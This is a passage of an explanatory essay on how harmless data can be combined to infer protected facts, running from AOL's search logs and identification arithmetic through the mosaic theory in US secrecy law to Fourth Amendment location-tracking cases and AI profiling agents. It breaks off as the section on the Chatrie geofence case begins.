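# Inferring protected facts from harmless data: how far limits on AI inputs can prevent it

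## How harmless facts combine to reveal a protected one

Many rules keep a fact secret by limiting the data from which someone could learn it. For example, a hospital deletes patients' names before sharing their records with researchers, and an AI developer deletes papers on dangerous pathogens from a model's training data. These rules are input-based safeguards, and the fact each one hides, such as a patient's illness or a way to make a weapon, is the protected fact. These safeguards are vulnerable to aggregation, in which someone learns the protected fact by combining pieces of data that reveal little on their own.

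In 2006, the internet company AOL published the search queries of 657,000 users for academics to study, replacing each name with a number. AOL insisted that the data held no personally identifiable information, CNN Money recounted. New York Times reporters then identified user No. 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. According to their report, which the privacy blog TeachPrivacy quotes, she had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in one named subdivision of Gwinnett County. Many people live in Lilburn and many Americans have the surname Arnold, but few people fit both descriptions. Once the reporters had her name, they could link her to three months of other searches, including "numb fingers".

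AOL had deleted the information it meant to protect, but observers could still work out some of it from the data that remained. The case raises the questions of when withholding data prevents such inference and what other controls can add when it doesn't.

### Where a control can act

Input limits can apply at three points. Before training a model, a developer can remove documents or passages on a chosen subject. Before releasing a dataset, a publisher can remove some entries or make them less precise, as AOL did. When a model or a human analyst is working on a task, a rule can limit which records they may open. Examples of this last kind include a warrant requirement for phone-location logs and a company policy that keeps medical files out of a chatbot's prompt.

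Other controls leave the inputs unchanged. An output-side control limits what a system may release. AOL could have kept the logs private and answered researchers' questions with counts, perhaps with some random noise added. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a refusal or a filter on its answers. A capability-side control limits what a model can do, or who may use a capable model. A use restriction is a law or contract term that forbids a purpose or an inference, even for someone who holds the data lawfully. AOL could have made every academic sign a promise not to identify anyone, but that contract would not have bound a reporter who got a copy of the file without signing it.

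These controls require different kinds of foresight. Whoever sets an input limit has to predict what the remaining data could reveal to observers they may never meet. An output filter is applied later, when there is an answer to inspect, but it has to detect whether that answer is dangerous. A use restriction doesn't require anyone to predict what can be inferred, but someone has to notice when it is violated.

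### Counting bits

Identifying a person takes little data, and the amount can be calculated. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so singling out one of about 340 million Americans takes log₂(340,000,000) ≈ 28.3 bits. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, learning that a person has an attribute shared by a fraction p of the population yields −log₂ p bits.

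Knowing a person's sex gives 1 bit of information. A birthday without the year gives 8.5 bits, since about one person in 365 shares it. A full date of birth gives 14.8 bits, since there are about 29,000 possible dates if we assume for simplicity that ages are spread evenly over 80 years. The average five-digit postcode, or ZIP code, covers about 7,500 people, which gives a little over 15 bits by the same formula.

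The three facts together give about 31 bits, nearly three more than are needed to single out one person among 340 million. Those 31 bits can distinguish 2.1 billion combinations. If people were spread evenly across them, about 85% would have a combination that no one else shared. That is close to the 87% that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found in 1990 census data, though the match is partly luck, because real people are not spread evenly.

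An attribute gives less information on average when its values are unevenly distributed. If one person in ten has a yes-or-no attribute, learning "yes" gives 3.3 bits and learning "no" gives only 0.15, so the average is 0.47 bits, less than half of what an even split would give. The same is true of postcodes, because most people live in the populous ones, where knowing the postcode narrows the search least. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook calculates more carefully that a postcode gives 13.8 bits, and that postcode, sex and date of birth together give 29.7. That total is still about 1.5 bits more than is needed to identify one person.

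A publisher who checks only the average will also miss that people in small postcodes are easier to identify. EFF compared postcode 90210 in Beverly Hills, with 21,733 residents, to 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky, where it counted 452. Knowing that someone in the United States lives in the first provides about 14 bits of identifying information, compared with about 19.5 for the second. Sex and date of birth make some 58,000 combinations, so on the same even-ages assumption, postcode, sex and date of birth together would single out roughly 69% of people in the Beverly Hills postcode and 99% in the Louisville one.

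Correlation also lowers the sum, because simply adding overlapping facts counts the overlap twice. In EFF's example, learning that someone is a Capricorn gives 3.58 bits on its own. It adds nothing if the person's birthday is already known, and 1.63 bits if only the birth month, December, is known, since 10 of the 31 days in December belong to Capricorn. The right procedure is to compute each new fact's probability given all the earlier ones. Dates of birth and postcodes overlap a little, for example in college towns and retirement communities, and as Cook notes, so do age and sex, because women live longer.

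Any combination of facts that supplies enough bits of information can identify a person. Deleting the postcode column removes at most the bits that the postcode supplied, and twenty-eight bits from search queries will identify someone just as well. So checking a dataset against a list of forbidden identifiers, however long, cannot settle whether it is safe.

### The condition a deletion has to meet

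A more general test needs three symbols. Let S be the protected fact, X the data that remain after the deletion, and K the observer's auxiliary information: what the observer already knows or can get elsewhere, which no rule on the released data controls. Deleting S protects it only if

P(S | X, K) ≈ P(S | K)

for every value that S might take. In words, someone who has both the remaining data and their own background knowledge should be hardly better placed to guess S than someone with the background knowledge alone. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) states the failure of this condition in nearly the same form: a disclosure happens when an observer's degree of belief in some proposition, given the output and the background, differs from their belief given the background alone.

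The baseline is K, so if the neighbours already know about an illness, they learn nothing from a dataset that confirms it. It is harder to decide how large a shift should count as a disclosure, and that is probably a question of policy more than mathematics. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) raises the problem for statistical agencies: if an inference with 99.99999% certainty is a disclosure, what about 99%, or 95%? Agencies exist to publish facts about groups, and those facts improve guesses about the groups' members. A table showing that nine in ten adults in a village work at the same mill changes the odds that each of them works there, but few people would call that table a breach.

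In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius set out a strict privacy standard under which access to a statistical database should let nobody learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful release can guarantee this regardless of what an observer already knows. In their example, the protected fact is the exact height of Terry Gross, the American radio host, and a database yields the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer who knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can combine that fact with the Lithuanian average to work out her height, though neither reveals it alone. The inference works even if Gross's own record is not in the database, so deleting it would not protect her.

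The proof generalises the trick. A useful release lets its readers learn some answers they could not have guessed. The proof turns those answers into a string of random-looking bits, then compares that string with the secret to make a new string, K, with a 0 wherever the two agree and a 1 wherever they differ. K looks like noise without the release, but an observer who has both can recompute the random-looking string and recover the secret. For example, suppose the published answer is a fair coin flip and K records only whether the secret bit matches it. Either piece alone leaves the odds on the secret at fifty-fifty, but the two together reveal it. Dwork and Naor extend the proof to answers that are only approximately right, so blurring the release doesn't avoid the problem.

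An observer with that K is unlikely in practice, and Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more natural observer, who knows the data of everybody except one person. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) interprets the theorem as showing that no bound on inference holds for every attacker's knowledge, though bounds may exist for specific kinds of knowledge. A claim that some deletion works therefore always depends on an assumption about K, even if that assumption is unstated. The claim can also stop being true, because other people keep publishing data and a publisher cannot take back a dataset that others have copied. One response is to promise less, as differential privacy does by guaranteeing only that a published result would be almost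 as likely without any one person's record.

### Information present and information extracted

So far the observer has been an ideal reasoner who draws every conclusion the data support, which real observers don't do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's standard theory of information, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they provide almost no usable information to an analyst who can't break the cipher.

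Xu and colleagues turn this into a measure, starting with the set of prediction methods the observer can use. They compare how well the best method in the set predicts S on average without seeing X with how well the best method does when it can use X. The improvement is the usable information that X holds about S for that observer. If the set includes every possible method, the measure reduces to Shannon's. Under Shannon's measure, no amount of computing on X can increase the information it carries about S, a result called the data processing inequality. With a smaller set of methods, computing on X can increase the usable information. For example, decryption lets a reader who could do nothing with the ciphertext read the plans.

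A more capable model adds methods for predicting S from X but leaves X unchanged, so the best available prediction can improve but cannot get worse. Two safeguards that look equally good today may therefore differ in how long they last. If the probability of S given K and the remaining data is the same as its probability given K alone, the data adds no information about S for a later model to extract. If S can still be inferred from the data with enough work, the safeguard lasts only as long as observers are unable or unwilling to do that work.

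Much everyday privacy depends on information being laborious to find and piece together, a protection US law calls practical obscurity. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this protection remains. They built an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can query online, and ran it on consenting volunteers. One volunteer's dossier included his home address, although he said, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet". The agent had inferred it from his e-mail domain, which was an abbreviation of the street name followed by the house number. Because the domain was public, much of the information in the address, in Shannon's sense, was already public too.

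Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators and gave them and the agent 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The investigators spent about four hours per case and answered 55% correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70. Seven people is a small sample, and the rules kept the investigators from interviewing anyone or visiting places, which they normally do. The agent also makes mistakes. Nearly all the volunteers who reviewed their dossiers found at least one error, and in one dossier the agent had mistaken a family cat with a Facebook page for the volunteer's sister. Still, an eighteenfold drop in cost lets observers extract more from the same data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift for pseudonymous accounts.

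By definition, the K in the condition includes whatever the observer could get elsewhere, but in practice observers used only the part that was worth the trouble of collecting. Now that an agent can query hundreds of sites for a few dollars, observers can also use more of K.

### Facts about people and hazardous technical knowledge

A home address and a method for making a weapon can both be protected facts, but there is some reason to expect deletion to affect them differently. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates two sorts of content in data. Some of it is arbitrary, like a randomly generated password, which has no pattern to learn, so a learner can memorise it but not derive it. The rest is structure, which a learner can pick up, reuse and sometimes work out unaided. The paper's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength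 from the rules alone, without seeing any human games. Mathematicians also derive new knowledge from axioms without any new data.

A house number is close to the arbitrary end, so it can't be worked out from general principles. An observer needs data that depends on it, as the e-mail domain did. If all such data were removed from both X and K, no model could infer the house number, but this is hard to do because other people hold most of that data.

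Technical knowledge is often easier to infer. If a dangerous method follows from ordinary chemistry, a model that reasons well enough could still work it out from any good set of chemistry textbooks, even after every description of the method has been deleted. The deletion makes this harder, which may help a lot while models are weak at the relevant reasoning, and less as they improve.

This division has exceptions. Much hazardous knowledge comes from experiments, such as which temperature works or which strain survives, and a model that has never seen the results may be unable to deduce them, just as it may be unable to deduce a house number. Personal facts also follow patterns. Dialect correlates with region and occupation with income, so a model that has learned these patterns from strangers can apply them to someone whose data it has never seen. The two cases also differ in what a filter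 has to prevent. One correct guess is enough to expose a person, but building a weapon generally takes a series of steps, so a filter may still work if it keeps the model from inferring just one of them.

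## National security secrecy: withholding harmless records for what they reveal together

Since the 1970s, US intelligence agencies have argued that they must sometimes withhold a harmless record because an adversary could combine it with others to infer a protected fact. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Courts later used the same name for an argument for limiting police surveillance. In secrecy law, the theory extends an input-based safeguard from the protected fact to any record that might lead to it. The number of records this covers depends on what the adversary already knows, which neither the agency nor a judge can fully determine.

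### Halkin and Sims

Judge Robb (1978) gave the best-known statement of the theory in *Halkin v. Helms*, a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The plaintiffs were 27 people and organisations who had opposed the Vietnam War. They accused the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, of collecting their international calls and telegrams without a warrant. The agency had searched its intercepts using watchlists that named about 1,200 Americans over the years. To win, the plaintiffs had to show that the NSA had acquired their own messages, but the Secretary of Defense refused to confirm or deny that it had.

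The plaintiffs argued that saying yes or no to whether the NSA had acquired their messages would reveal nothing about its methods. Robb called this naive. Each plaintiff knew which circuits had carried their messages, and so did any foreign organisation at the other end. A foreign government that had been in touch with several plaintiffs could compare those whose messages the NSA had acquired with those it had missed, and work out which circuits the agency monitored.

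For example, suppose a government had reached five plaintiffs over five different circuits, and the NSA acquired everything on the circuits it monitored. Five yes-or-no answers would then tell that government which of the 32 possible combinations of circuits the NSA was monitoring. The auxiliary information is the government's own record of whom it contacted and how. Someone without that record would learn much less from the same answers.

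Robb also argued more broadly that foreign intelligence work is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair, because analysts fit together thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces. Judges are poorly placed to follow that work, so Robb held that they must give the executive "utmost deference" when it claims a military secret. The appeals judges read the government's classified affidavits in private before they upheld the secrecy claim. But the plaintiffs' lawyers could not see or answer those affidavits, and the plaintiffs' case could not go ahead without the withheld fact.

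Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that much of the mosaic was already public. Congress had held extensive hearings on SHAMROCK, the programme under which telegraph companies gave the NSA their international traffic, and the government had admitted in another lawsuit to acquiring six of the plaintiff's messages. The trial judge had heard the NSA's secret testimony and still thought that confirming SHAMROCK interceptions would do no harm. This seems a good objection to Robb's argument about circuits, since a programme that took in all telegrams entering or leaving the country reveals little about which ones it selected. Robb answered that the NSA had processed the intercepts from SHAMROCK and its other programme identically, so the same reasoning covered both.

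In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court approved the theory for requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. An attorney and a doctor had asked the CIA who carried out MKULTRA, a research programme on controlling human behaviour in which some researchers gave people LSD without their knowledge. The work involved at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers. The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts and named 59 institutions that had consented to disclosure, but withheld the names of 21 other institutions and all the researchers.

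A statute protects "intelligence sources", and the Court held that the researchers were sources. An institution's name was less sensitive, but someone who knew the field could often deduce from it who had done the work. The CIA's director could therefore withhold "superficially innocuous information" if it might lead an observer to a source. The Court's example was a CIA subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal. Anyone can read the journal, but a foreign government that learns of the subscription learns what the agency is interested in.

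The Supreme Court also gave two reasons for deferring to the director. The director knows "the whole picture," which judges don't, and even an explanation of why a record must stay secret can tell a foreign agency something useful. The second reason makes secrecy claims hard for courts to review, because if an agency describes its mosaic in enough detail for a judge to check, an adversary may be able to use that description to complete it.

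Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the Court had defined "source" far too broadly. Marshall noted that the CIA itself had declassified the lists of researchers, then refused the trial judge's repeated invitations to reclassify them. But he accepted that an agency could withhold details that would lead an observer to a truly confidential source. The justices disagreed about which facts deserve protection, but none of them doubted that harmless details can reveal protected facts when combined.

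### Classification by compilation

The rule for officials who classify documents is narrower. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if together the items reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. The wording comes from an earlier order. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, quoted it when reporting that the US Navy had told its classifiers to consider compilations because of the volume of data on its networks.

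This rule is stricter than *Sims* because the official has to identify a relationship that the compilation reveals. The possibility that an adversary might someday find a use for the items isn't enough. But the rule restricts only the compilation, so anyone who can get the unclassified items can still put them together.

For that reason, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on classification practice adapted from a 1992 article, argues that officials should leave such compilations unclassified unless the compiler has added expert judgment or new facts. In its hypothetical example, the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, which leaves it unclear whether a list of 23 locations, or of 499, is classified. A rule that protects only a "substantially complete" list has the same problem, and a patient adversary can stay under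 any threshold by collecting the items separately.

This possibility came up in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a lawsuit by a newspaper reporter who had asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. An Army regulation stated that the ratings for any single unit were unclassified, so the trial judge ordered the ratings released, pointing out that different people could ask for one unit each. The Army replied that it would have noticed such requests and refused them, and the appeals court sided with the Army. However, right after first denying the reporter's request, the Army had also changed its regulation to classify each unit's ratings, which fixed the weakness the judge had identified.

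The chapter recommends the same fix more generally, which is to withhold at least one of the pieces of information needed to infer a secret. When officials choose what to withhold, they should assume the reader is an expert in the field who knows everything the government has already released. If they could do this perfectly, the remaining records would add nothing to what such a reader could infer. But they would have to foresee every inference, and they can't take back information that is already public.

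*Classification of Compilations of Information* also argues, less convincingly, that because releasing one unclassified item does no damage by definition, releasing any number of them must do none. This assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage done by each item. The assumption fails when items are combined to infer something none of them reveals alone, as with the coin flip and the matching bit.

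### Pozen's critique and the government's reply

Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that lawyers usually offer it as an argument for doing something. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the best-known critique of that argument, traces how federal agencies asserted the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

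Pozen's main complaint, which he made in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, is that a mosaic claim is nearly impossible to rebut. The agency predicts that some adversary could use a record, perhaps in an unknown way. A person asking for the record can't show that no such adversary exists, and if no harm ever follows, the agency can credit its own secrecy. Pozen expects agencies to make such claims most often when their other grounds for withholding are weak.

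The theory also has no natural limit, since almost any record could become more dangerous when combined with another. Pozen considers every FOIA case essentially a mosaic case, because people combine information whenever they learn anything. On this view, the mosaic metaphor gives judges no reason to treat some cases differently.

Judges do tend to treat them differently, by deferring to the government. Pozen's worst example is *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings to the press and public after September 11. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that the court relied heavily on testimony from an FBI counterterrorism expert who advanced the mosaic theory. The judges did not ask what might come out at any particular hearing. Paraphrasing the government, their opinion described the court as unable to see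 the mosaic. Pozen asked why a court should be less able to see it than anyone else.

At the time of the interview, only one FOIA requester had defeated a mosaic claim. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on how often the FBI used warrants that let it delay telling the target about a search. The government argued that adversaries would adapt to the numbers, but the judge assessed the argument independently and found it too weak. Pozen conceded that the government wins most national security cases anyway, so its record in mosaic cases can't show by itself that the mosaic theory caused those wins.

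The government's best reply to Pozen is that a judge cannot know what other information an adversary has. The D.C. Circuit (2003) accepted this argument in *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice*, a lawsuit seeking the names of people detained in the investigation of the September 11 attacks. The trial judge had ordered the names released, partly because terrorist groups probably already knew which of their members were in custody. The appeals court said it had "no way of assessing that likelihood". Even a group that knew of some arrests could use a complete list to learn which members investigators had missed. Because the group knew where its members had been in September 2001, the list would also show where investigators were looking.

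This is a good reason to listen to counterterrorism officials, who have studied what these groups know and can often recognise a dangerous detail that a judge would overlook. But officials are also estimating, and withholding a record helps only if the adversary knows enough to use it but not enough to infer the protected fact without it. An agency that shows only that its adversary is well informed has supported the first condition, but has also given a reason to think that the adversary could infer the fact anyway.

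Judge David Tatel dissented in the detainee case. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he wrote that the majority's approach "drastically diminishes, if not eliminates" the role of judges in such disputes. Pozen took a more moderate position, that courts should defer without giving up their review. Judges can do some of that review without knowing everything the adversary knows. They can ask which protected fact is at risk and how the record would lead to it, as Robb did with the circuits. They can also ask how much is already public. In a 1987 case over a Pentagon bulletin of research reports, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, accepted the compilation theory but sent the case back, partly to find out whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available at public libraries.

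### Testing secrecy on capable readers

Agencies could also test a mosaic claim directly by giving harmless records to good analysts and seeing what they work out. The FBI tried something like this. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), Judge Williams recounted that in 1982 the bureau's director, William Webster, had described a test called "Operation Mosaic" that involved seemingly innocuous information released under FOIA. The plaintiff wanted the FBI's records on the mosaic theory. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, the appeals court found that the bureau had not explained how it knew that certain files had been destroyed.

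In the spring of 1964, before China had exploded its first nuclear bomb, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began a more demanding test. The Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might build a bomb next, was meant to find out whether a few capable people could design a credible nuclear weapon without access to secrets. Three physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience took part, two at a time. They could read anything in the open literature but nothing classified. When they wanted an experimental result, they described the experiment, and the laboratory's staff told them what it would probably have shown.

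The work took just under three years and about three person-years of effort. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) described the outcome for the laboratory, though the public version is heavily redacted. The reviewers judged the design credible. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* reports the conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, and quotes a participant who called the work "truly a do-it-yourself project".

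The physicists had some advantages that a real newcomer might lack. They knew that such weapons work, and the laboratory answered their questions about experiments honestly. They also produced only a design, while a country that wants a bomb has to obtain the material and build it. So the experiment is better evidence about the secrecy of designs than about the difficulty of getting a weapon. It suggests that secrecy protects designs poorly. *Classification of Compilations of Information* cites 15 person-years as a guide to what counts as substantial effort, a figure that officials used in declassification decisions during the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicists needed about a fifth of that effort.

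The government faced a similar problem in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had written an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. He had used published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and had no access to classified documents. The government argued that it could restrict even public information once someone had combined it in a dangerous way. That March, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the article. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster.

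The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher working for the defence found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, because officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the government may suppress a compilation of public facts.

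Morland's article is a less clean test than the Nth Country Experiment because some of the people he interviewed knew secrets and may have given him hints. But it shows that an order against one publisher achieves little when others can consult the same sources. The lawsuit probably made things worse by signalling that Morland had got something right. The Supreme Court later described this danger in *Sims*, noting that explaining why something is secret can give part of it away.

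### Cheaper readers

The readers in these episodes were people, so the results don't measure what an AI system could derive from unclassified material. The nearest measurement is on a different task, compiling dossiers on individuals. Paleka and colleagues built an agent that matched professional investigators at this task for a fraction of the cost. If the cost of compiling technical and military records falls similarly, three person-years of reading will no longer be much of an obstacle, and secrecy that relies on that labour will weaken.

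Withholding could still be useful against such a reader, because a model's guess is not a confirmed fact. The profiling agent made mistakes, and a foreign agency can't ask its target to correct a dossier. The D.C. Circuit relied on this difference between a guess and a confirmed fact in the detainee case, quoting an earlier ruling that official acknowledgment "ends all doubt". An agency that expects adversaries to infer a fact may reasonably refuse to confirm it, but this only preserves their uncertainty, which shrinks as their guesses improve.

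A direct test would repeat the Nth Country Experiment with a model in place of the physicists. The model would receive only unclassified documents, and people with security clearances would grade what it produced. Developers who filter hazardous papers out of training data face much the same question about what a model can reconstruct. But an agency that ran this test would have good reason to classify a worrying result, so public evidence will probably remain scarce whether or not models can infer secrets this way.

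## Jones, Carpenter and Chatrie: when collecting location data becomes a search

US agencies developed the mosaic theory to justify withholding records. From 2010, criminal defendants used the same reasoning against the government, arguing that police who collect enough innocuous facts about a person's movements learn something the Constitution protects. Where judges accept this argument, police need a warrant to collect the data, so the rule is an input-based safeguard. Applying it requires deciding how much data is enough to trigger it. The Supreme Court considered that question for years, but in June 2026 it stopped considering how much data was enough in cases about phone location data.

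### Banks, beepers and the legal meaning of a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to conduct a search, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't restrict police conduct that doesn't count as a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about FBI agents who recorded a man's calls from a phone booth, the main test for a search has been whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Under the third-party doctrine, people give up that expectation in information they voluntarily hand to a business. In the 1970s the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to let police obtain a customer's cheques from his bank and a caller's dialled numbers from the phone company without a warrant. In *United States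 v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that officers did not conduct a search when they used a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, because anyone on the road could have seen where the car went.

Under both rules, courts assess each fact separately. If seeing a car at one junction is not a search, seeing it at a thousand junctions is not a search either. The defendant in *Knotts* warned that police could then watch any citizen around the clock. The Court answered that different principles might apply if technology ever allowed that.

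### Maynard and Jones: a month of someone's movements

In 2005, police in Washington suspected Antoine Jones, who ran a nightclub, of dealing drugs. They got a warrant to attach a GPS tracker to his wife's Jeep, but they attached it a day late and in Maryland, where the warrant did not apply, as Welty recounts in *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking*. They then tracked him for 28 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*, prosecutors used his trips to a stash house to tie him to a drug conspiracy, and he received a life sentence.

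The D.C. Circuit reversed Jones's conviction in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), which was named for his co-defendant. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote for a panel that included David Tatel, who had dissented in the detainee case. Ginsburg gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not settle the matter. The first was that a stranger might see any one trip, but the chance that anyone would see all of a month's trips is practically nil. For example, if a stranger had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing each of 50 trips, the chance of noticing all of them would be one in 10⁵⁰. Jones had therefore exposed each trip to the public, but not the whole month of trips.

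A series of movements also reveals more than each movement does on its own. Ginsburg wrote that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but an observer would draw a different conclusion if she went to a baby-supply shop a few weeks later. He cited *CIA v. Sims*, applying to police surveillance the argument that the CIA had used to protect its researchers' names.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed on the result but disagreed about the reason. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Roberts, Kennedy, Thomas and Sotomayor, relied on the physical trespass: officers had attached a device to a vehicle without a valid warrant. That reasoning would apply to one day of tracking as much as to the 28 days in this case. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan, thought the trespass was trivial and relied instead on the length of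 the tracking. Following a car for weeks used to take so many officers that police rarely did it, and people reasonably expected that they wouldn't. Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets. He did not say exactly when tracking becomes too long, but he was sure that the police had passed that point before four weeks.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion and wrote separately to agree with Alito about long-term tracking. Five justices thus supported the idea that compiling a long record of someone's movements can be a search even if each movement was public. Sotomayor went further than Alito, warning that even short-term monitoring can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. Scalia objected that nobody had explained why four weeks of tracking was "surely" too long.

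Alito's argument depends on the cost of surveillance. Jones's movements were always visible from the street, but the expense of following people had kept police from recording such movements, just as the work involved had kept strangers from compiling dossiers. Once a cheap device could replace a surveillance team, only a legal rule could restore the protection that expense had provided.

### Carpenter and the argument from inference

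In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police used location data that phone companies had already collected. Agents investigating a string of robberies sought cell-site records, which log the antenna a phone connects to, for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, using court orders that required less than probable cause. One phone company turned over 127 days of records, and the order to another was for seven days. The records contained 12,898 location points, and prosecutors used them to show that Carpenter's phone was near four of the robberies, according to FindLaw.

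Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a 5–4 majority that obtaining these records was a search. People carry their phones almost everywhere, so the records show their movements into homes and doctors' offices as well as along public roads. With a GPS tracker, police have to choose a target before they start, but a phone company keeps records on all its customers, so police can look up the past movements of anyone who later becomes a suspect.

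Roberts declined to extend the third-party doctrine to the records. A phone generates them just by operating, and people can hardly take part in modern life without one, so he did not think phone users shared their location in any ordinary sense. He called the ruling narrow. The UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* quotes the subjects he set aside, including security cameras and downloads of data about every phone connected to a given antenna.

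The government also argued that the records were too imprecise for collecting them to count as a search. The records placed Carpenter's phone in a sector covering between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, so police still had to infer that he was at the shops. Roberts replied, quoting *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), that the Court had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". In *Kyllo*, federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at a house and inferred from the heat of its walls and roof that someone was growing marijuana under lamps. The dissenters argued that the agents had only measured heat outside the house and drawn inferences from it. Scalia answered for the majority that someone has to interpret the readings of any such device. If the need for interpretation meant there was no search, the Fourth Amendment would cover hardly any sensing technology.

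But Scalia added in a footnote that an inference alone is not a search. In *Kyllo*, the search was measuring the heat. *Carpenter* likewise restricts how police obtain cell-site records, but does not stop them from reasoning about records they already hold lawfully.

### The problem of the threshold

Roberts's majority opinion in Carpenter held that obtaining seven days of cell-site records was enough to be a search, and left shorter periods undecided. The seven-day figure came from the shorter of the two court orders, and nobody had shown that seven days of records reveal anything that six days would not.

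The law professor Orin Kerr had predicted this kind of difficulty in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), written after *Jones*. Courts had traditionally decided whether each step of police conduct was a search. Under the mosaic theory, they also have to decide whether several steps that are not searches individually amount to a search together. Kerr argued that judges would first need to settle which steps to group, such as whether to count a day of GPS tracking together with a week of phone records, or with another agency's tracking the year before. They would also need to decide whether the theory covers only collection or later analysis too, and which evidence to exclude when surveillance began lawfully but went on too long.

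An officer would have trouble knowing when lawful observation was about to become a search. Kerr also expected technology to change faster than courts could settle these questions, and he thought legislatures were better placed to write the rules. His objections make a good case against the mosaic theory as a rule for police, but its factual premise, that a month of movements reveals more than a day's, is still true.

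Steven Bellovin, Renée Hutchins, Tony Jebara and Sebastian Zimmeck tried in *When Enough Is Enough* (2014) to answer Scalia's objection with evidence from machine learning. They proposed measuring how accurately programs predict private facts as location data accumulate. Police would need a warrant to collect enough data to predict such facts above a chosen accuracy. In a Nokia competition, researchers had already estimated phone users' sex, age, marital status and occupation from their location histories. In other experiments, programs became much better at identifying someone's partner after five days of data. For ethnicity, accuracy stayed roughly flat for five weeks, jumped, and jumped again after 28 weeks.

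These results are evidence that a little more data can sometimes reveal a lot more, but they don't yield a single threshold. The limit might be five days if the protected fact is a relationship, or five weeks if it is ethnicity. Someone still has to decide how accurate a guess must be before it counts as an intrusion, the same choice statistical agencies face over disclosure.

The results also depend on the programs that researchers had at the time. A better program may extract the same fact from fewer days of data, as Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information implies. Bellovin and colleagues accepted that the rules should allow for foreseeable improvements, including future programs run on old data. But a threshold based on accuracy would then keep falling, and courts would have to either revise it after every substantial advance or set it once by guessing at future advances.

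### Chatrie and the two-hour request

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He had apparently been talking on a phone as he approached, but police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose data about phones that were in a chosen area at a chosen time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and was receiving more than 11,000 a year by 2020. According to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, and more than 500 million users had switched it on. The warrant covered phones within 150 metres of the credit union.

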